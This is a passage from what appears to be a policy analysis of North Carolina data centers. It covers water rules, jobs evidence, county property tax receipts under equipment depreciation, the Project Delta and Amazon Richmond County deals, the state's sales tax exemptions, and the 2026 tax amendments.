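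| Noise | Decibel limits, quieter equipment and distance from homes | Several sites close together |
| Diesel exhaust | Cleaner engines and limits on running hours | Dense clusters, as in northern Virginia |
| On-site turbines | Controls remove most nitrogen oxides, but not carbon dioxide | The state's carbon goals |
| Water and pollution at Duke's power plants | Very little | Almost everywhere |

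This favors rules over a pause for most local harms, but only if someone has the power to write them. The Haw River Assembly told Alamance residents that the county could require closed-loop cooling, but Charlotte's staff say a city can't require a specific cooling system because that falls under the building code. Govly's summary of a task force meeting also mentions legal constraints on limiting data centers' water use. Charlotte can ask for a water conservation plan and recover the cost of upgrades, but it probably needs the legislature to pass something like Senate Bill 730 before it can require a specific cooling system.

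Where data centers cluster, there are options besides limiting their number. Water Foundation's *Water & Data Centers* (2026) recommends that officials consider the combined effects of nearby data centers and other large water users before approving a site. North Carolina could go further by capping total withdrawals from a river and letting data centers compete with other users for what remains, though this would also require new powers.

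Rules for individual sites have the least effect on the water that power plants use. At full power, the 3,388 MW of proposals that NCEJN counted would evaporate about 32 million gallons a day if they all relied on evaporative cooling, and perhaps less than one million with closed loops. At Masley's national average, the power plants supplying them would use about 94 million gallons a day either way, plus the water needed to generate the closed loops' extra electricity. Counties can't reduce that figure by regulating cooling systems. Lawmakers could limit total electricity demand or require data centers to pay for wind and solar power, which use almost no water. A two-year pause would only delay the water use unless lawmakers took one of these steps before it ended.

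## Jobs and tax revenue

A host county puts up with a data center mainly for the property tax. Atwater reported that Sonya Cox, a Stokes County commissioner, said at a January hearing on Project Delta, "Do I want a data center? Not so much." But she wanted modern schools and more paramedics, and thought the revenue could pay for them.

### Many construction jobs, few permanent ones

Building a data center takes far more people than running one. In Virginia, Stafford County's *Fiscal Impact Analysis* estimates that building a $1 billion, 250,000-square-foot data center would directly support about 1,600 temporary jobs, and that the finished site would have about 30 jobs.

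Some officials consider the small workforce an advantage. Catawba County's manager, Mary Furtado, told UNC Media Hub that existing employers don't feel threatened by data centers, which need few workers. Phil Berger, the Republican leader of the state Senate, said in Business North Carolina that a data center could bring in a great deal of tax revenue without a matching expense, such as new schools.

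Forecasts of data center employment often include jobs at suppliers and local shops. In *Data Centers and Local Job Creation*, economist Michael Hicks objects that the usual method counts every new job as a net gain, even if the worker left another employer in the same county. He compared how employment changed in Texas counties after data centers opened with how it changed in counties that had none. He found no clear net gain in information jobs, and about 195 more jobs in nonresidential building construction for each data center. His estimates are too imprecise to rule out a small permanent gain.

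Economists Dany Bahar and Greg Wright compared places that got a data center with places where a developer had announced one and then canceled it. Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects* reports that they found a gain of roughly 100 to 200 jobs in a typical county and no change in wages. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft donate to Brookings, but so small a gain hardly helps their case. A better reason for caution is that the findings have changed a lot. In May, Bahar and Wright's *Data Centers and Local Labor Markets* (2026) used about half as many data centers and found that total private employment rose by 4% to 5%.

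Other researchers have found larger effects, mostly in cities. *Data centers boost jobs 4% in cities* (Yue and Zeng, 2026) reports that employment eventually rose by about 4.1% in metropolitan counties but barely changed in less populous ones. *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI* (Alvarez, Argente and colleagues, 2026) also reports lasting gains in jobs and businesses, along with higher house prices. These results can all be true if most of the extra work goes to places that already have contractors and equipment suppliers.

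Richmond County should therefore expect few jobs beyond those at the site itself. Stokes County is officially part of the Winston-Salem metropolitan area, but many of the suppliers are probably in neighboring Forsyth County.

Some of the jobs tied to data centers are at suppliers. Amazon says its fiber-optic cable deal with Corning will create 1,000 jobs at Corning's North Carolina plants. The cable is for data centers across the country, so a moratorium in North Carolina would probably have little effect on those jobs.

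### How a county's receipts rise and fall

North Carolina counties tax land and buildings, which they revalue every four to eight years. They also tax equipment, which they value every year, and servers lose value quickly.

A hypothetical $1 billion site, divided as in Stafford County, has a $330 million building and $670 million of equipment. In this example, the county charges 60 cents in tax per $100 of value, the building holds its value, and the equipment loses a fifth of its original cost each year. The owner replaces all the equipment after five years at the same price.

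| Year | Value of equipment | Tax on equipment | Tax on building | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $670 million | $4.0 million | $2.0 million | $6.0 million |
| 2 | $536 million | $3.2 million | $2.0 million | $5.2 million |
| 3 | $402 million | $2.4 million | $2.0 million | $4.4 million |
| 4 | $268 million | $1.6 million | $2.0 million | $3.6 million |
| 5 | $134 million | $0.8 million | $2.0 million | $2.8 million |
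| 6, after replacement | $670 million | $4.0 million | $2.0 million | $6.0 million |

The county's receipts fall by more than half and then recover, averaging $4.4 million a year. Real receipts would usually be steadier because owners replace different equipment at different times. The state Commerce Department assumes that they replace servers every 5.5 years, power equipment every 10 and cooling equipment every 20. A campus that opens one building at a time would also have servers of different ages. But an owner could keep old servers longer or leave without replacing them.

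Officials in Stafford County described an "ebb and flow" of revenue as equipment loses value, according to Potomac Local. A county can protect itself by basing its regular budget on the low years and spending any revenue above that level on one-time projects.

### Project Delta

Engineered Land Solutions (ELS), the developer of Project Delta, forecasts more than $40 million a year in tax revenue and 250 to 500 permanent jobs at full buildout, according to an opponents' petition, *Protect Stokes County! Reject Project Delta!* In March, a company spokesperson warned that the lawsuit over the project could mean "no raises for teachers" and higher taxes, WHQR (2026) reported.

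Hicks estimated much less, $20 million to $40 million over ten years. WHQR's *Report challenges tax revenue projections for Stokes County data center* (2026) attributes the gap to the assumed size of the investment. Hicks assumed $1 billion, while ELS says the total could exceed $7 billion, which Hicks called "just not plausible." ELS chief executive Drew Nations replied that Hicks's report didn't adequately explain why the project would fall short. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which had sued over the rezoning, paid for Hicks's report, and ELS needs the county's approval to build.

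But size doesn't explain the whole gap. Seven times Hicks's estimate is $14 million to $28 million a year, still well short of $40 million. In the example above, a $7 billion site would pay $42 million in its first year but only $19 million in its fifth, for an average of $31 million. So ELS's figure may be for a year in which nearly all the equipment is new, although a higher tax rate could also explain it.

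Nations said the revenue could make Stokes County's teachers among the highest paid in the state and lower property taxes. Those would be permanent commitments, so the county would need to know how much revenue it could count on in a bad year.

The jobs forecast is less unusual. For a $7 billion project, it equals 36 to 71 jobs per $1 billion, compared with about 30 in Stafford County's analysis. But if Hicks is right about the project's size, the site might employ only a few dozen people.

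### Amazon in Richmond County

Amazon expects its $10 billion campus to create at least 500 jobs. In return, Richmond County agreed to pay the company cash grants for 20 years equal to 50% of the property tax and 65% of the personal property tax (the tax on equipment) for each of 20 proposed buildings. Carolina Journal's *Amazon plans $10B AI data center in Richmond County* reports that to qualify, Amazon must invest $1 billion and create 50 jobs by the end of 2030, a tenth of what it announced.

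The deal could still almost double the county's property tax revenue. If Amazon builds the full $10 billion and the value splits and declines as in the example, the county would keep as much tax after the grants, on average, as it would collect from $3.1 billion of ordinary property. Its entire tax base in 2023 was $3.2 billion, according to Business North Carolina. If Amazon stopped at $1 billion, the gain would be about 10%.

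But the county would be returning 58% of Amazon's taxes, an incentive it may not have needed to offer. Axios' *Amazon to invest $10 billion into AI data centers in North Carolina* (2025) reports that Duke Energy had spent years helping the county improve the site, which is near one of the utility's gas plants. Brookings reports that power, land and fiber connections determine where the largest companies build, and that state incentives equal only about 2% of construction spending in counties with hyperscale sites. Potomac Local reported that Stafford County officials complained that long-term incentives left residents with "almost zero upside" from sites tied to Amazon.

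Brian Balfour of the John Locke Foundation called the Richmond County package a "crony deal" because longtime local businesses don't get the same break. Opponents of data centers and free-market conservatives can agree on this point. Senate Bill 730 would have banned local incentives for new projects.

### The record in Lenoir and Maiden

Apple's data center in Maiden, a small town in Catawba County, is the best evidence for the revenue argument. Taxes from the site, built in 2009, helped the town build a new town hall and fire station while lowering its tax rate, according to UNC Media Hub.

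Property tax bills also suggest that Maiden depends heavily on Apple. The NC Housing Coalition's *Analysis of North Carolina's Proposed "Property Tax Cap"* (2026) calculated that a limit on tax increases would have saved Apple's data center more than all the town's homeowners combined. A lower tax rate saves owners money in proportion to the value of their taxable property, so Apple's property must be worth more than all those homes together. Furtado warned that relying too heavily on any one industry "isn't healthy."

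Google's data center in Lenoir opened in 2007, and the company announced a $1 billion expansion there in 2026, according to Carolina Public Press. This is good evidence that a data center can last for decades, but it doesn't show how many people work at the site or how much tax revenue local governments have kept after incentives. The state's tax exemption law doesn't require companies to report jobs.

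The industry's statewide total is harder to interpret. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition told Carolina Public Press that data centers delivered more than $1.3 billion in state and local taxes in 2024. The Commerce Department's figures imply that existing data centers hold roughly $2.8 billion to $4.2 billion of equipment. At 60 cents per $100, the yearly property tax on that equipment would be at most $25 million. Property tax on buildings and other taxes would add to that, but the industry's total probably also includes taxes paid by builders, suppliers and workers.

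### What the state doesn't tax

North Carolina first exempted large data centers from sales tax on their electricity and equipment in 2006, while trying to attract the industry. In 2015 lawmakers opened the exemption to sites with several tenants and an investment of at least $75 million. Jason Saine, the Republican who championed that change and is now a lobbyist, still defends it as a way to compete with other states and support rural tax bases, according to WFAE's *Data centers in NC don't pay taxes on their supplies* (2026).

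The equipment exemptions cover servers, software, generators and cooling systems. An owner has to offer health insurance and meet local wage standards but doesn't have to create a minimum number of jobs. Virginia requires 50 new jobs and Illinois 20. Amazon reportedly received no state incentives for Richmond County, but that doesn't prevent it from claiming these exemptions.

Legislative staff expected the 2015 exemption to cost $4 million a year. In April 2026, North Carolina Department of Commerce's *Sales & Use Tax Exemptions for Data Centers* (2026) put the cost at $45 million to $57 million. The department also estimated the cost if developers built all 6,300 MW of projects then planned or under construction:

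| Exemption | Existing sites | If everything planned gets built | Since the 2026 budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | $20 million a year | $160 million a year more | Repealed |
| Replacement equipment | $25–37 million a year | $205–308 million a year more | Still exempt |
| Equipment for new sites | | $1.5–2.3 billion in total | Still exempt |

These estimates are rough because companies didn't have to report what they saved. They are probably too low for AI data centers, whose chips cost far more per megawatt than ordinary servers.

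The budget that Governor Stein signed on July 7 repealed only the sales tax exemption for electricity. Data centers now pay 7% tax on their power, according to EY's *North Carolina repeals sales and use tax exemption for electricity* (2026). A 50 MW site with a yearly power bill of $20 million would pay $1.4 million. Carolina Journal reports that the state expects to collect $21.4 million in the 2026–27 fiscal year. The North Carolina Department of Revenue's *Important Notice* (2026) requires owners to report the tax they pay on electricity every quarter, starting on October 30, but the public will still not know what the equipment exemptions cost.

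Lawmakers had several proposals to go further:

- **House Bill 1213** would have repealed all the data center exemptions from July 1, 2026. Its main sponsors were the same three representatives who filed the moratorium bill, WFAE reported. A committee later substituted a version with a different title.
- **House Bill 1180** would have repealed exemptions from January 2027 and made utilities apply for large-load tariffs within 180 days, according to UNC School of Government.
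- **Stein's plan** would have phased out the exemptions for construction, electricity and equipment by 2032. The Data Center Coalition said this would signal that the state was "closed for business," according to E&E News' *Data centers push back on North Carolina's tax plan*.

The case for keeping the exemptions depends on how many data centers would otherwise go elsewhere. WFAE cites a Georgia audit that found 70% of data centers there would have come without the state's exemptions. If the same is true in North Carolina, the state would lose some projects under a full repeal but could tax most of the rest.

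Diorio argues that the exemptions also encourage companies to replace their servers sooner. That would help counties, because new servers restore the property tax base. But local governments give up their share of the sales tax, typically about 2.25%. On the $670 million of equipment in the example, that is $15 million, more than the $12 million of property tax it would produce in five years.

The House may reconsider these exemptions in 2027, when Democrats take control. Rep. Deb Butler, who wants to lead the House finance committee, has said she is working on ways to end "favorite son" exemptions, according to The Carolinian's *NC's new constitutional amendments pose financial dilemmas for state, local lawmakers* (2026).

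### The two tax amendments

In November, voters approved two constitutional amendments on taxes, with 62% and 60% of the vote. The Durham organizers had warned that the amendments would save data centers money and could reduce funding for public services.

The first measure lowers the cap on the state income tax rate from 7% to 3.5% on January 1, 2027. The cap applies to corporations as well as individuals, but it won't change what data center owners pay now, because the corporate rate is already 2% and is due to reach zero by 2030. It would help those companies only if a future legislature wanted to raise the rate above 3.5%. The scheduled cuts matter much more. If they continue and equipment stays exempt, the state will collect sales tax on a data center's electricity, but no corporate income tax and no sales tax on its servers.

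The organizers had a better argument about the second amendment, which requires lawmakers to limit increases in local property taxes. The NC Housing Coalition, an advocacy group that opposed the amendment, applied a limit of 2% a year plus growth to each county's most recent revaluation. Under that limit, the average homeowner would have saved $84 a year, while the largest corporate owner in most counties would have saved between $50,000 and $1.7 million. In Richmond County, Duke Energy Progress would have saved more than $630,000.

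The arithmetic is sound, but it applies to any large property owner, and the result depends on a law that doesn't exist yet. The North Carolina General Assembly's *Session Law 2026-5* (2026) only requires lawmakers to limit increases in the levy and allows them to include exceptions. Chris McLaughlin, in *Property Tax Legislation Round Up*, suggests that they could limit total tax collections, tax rates or appraised values. A limit like Florida's 3% limit on appraisals for primary residences wouldn't help a data center. Lawmakers must also decide whether to limit taxes on all property or only on real estate, according to the John Locke Foundation's *How Much Is Too Much*. That choice matters a lot to data centers because so much of their value is in equipment.

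The new law could also weaken a county's reason for hosting a data center. If lawmakers don't make an exception for growth, a county that gains a $1 billion site may have to cut its tax rate instead of spending the new revenue on schools. When a data center replaces its servers, a county whose receipts had fallen from $6 million to $2.8 million might also not be allowed to collect the full $6 million again, unless the law treats new servers as growth or lets the county save unused increases.
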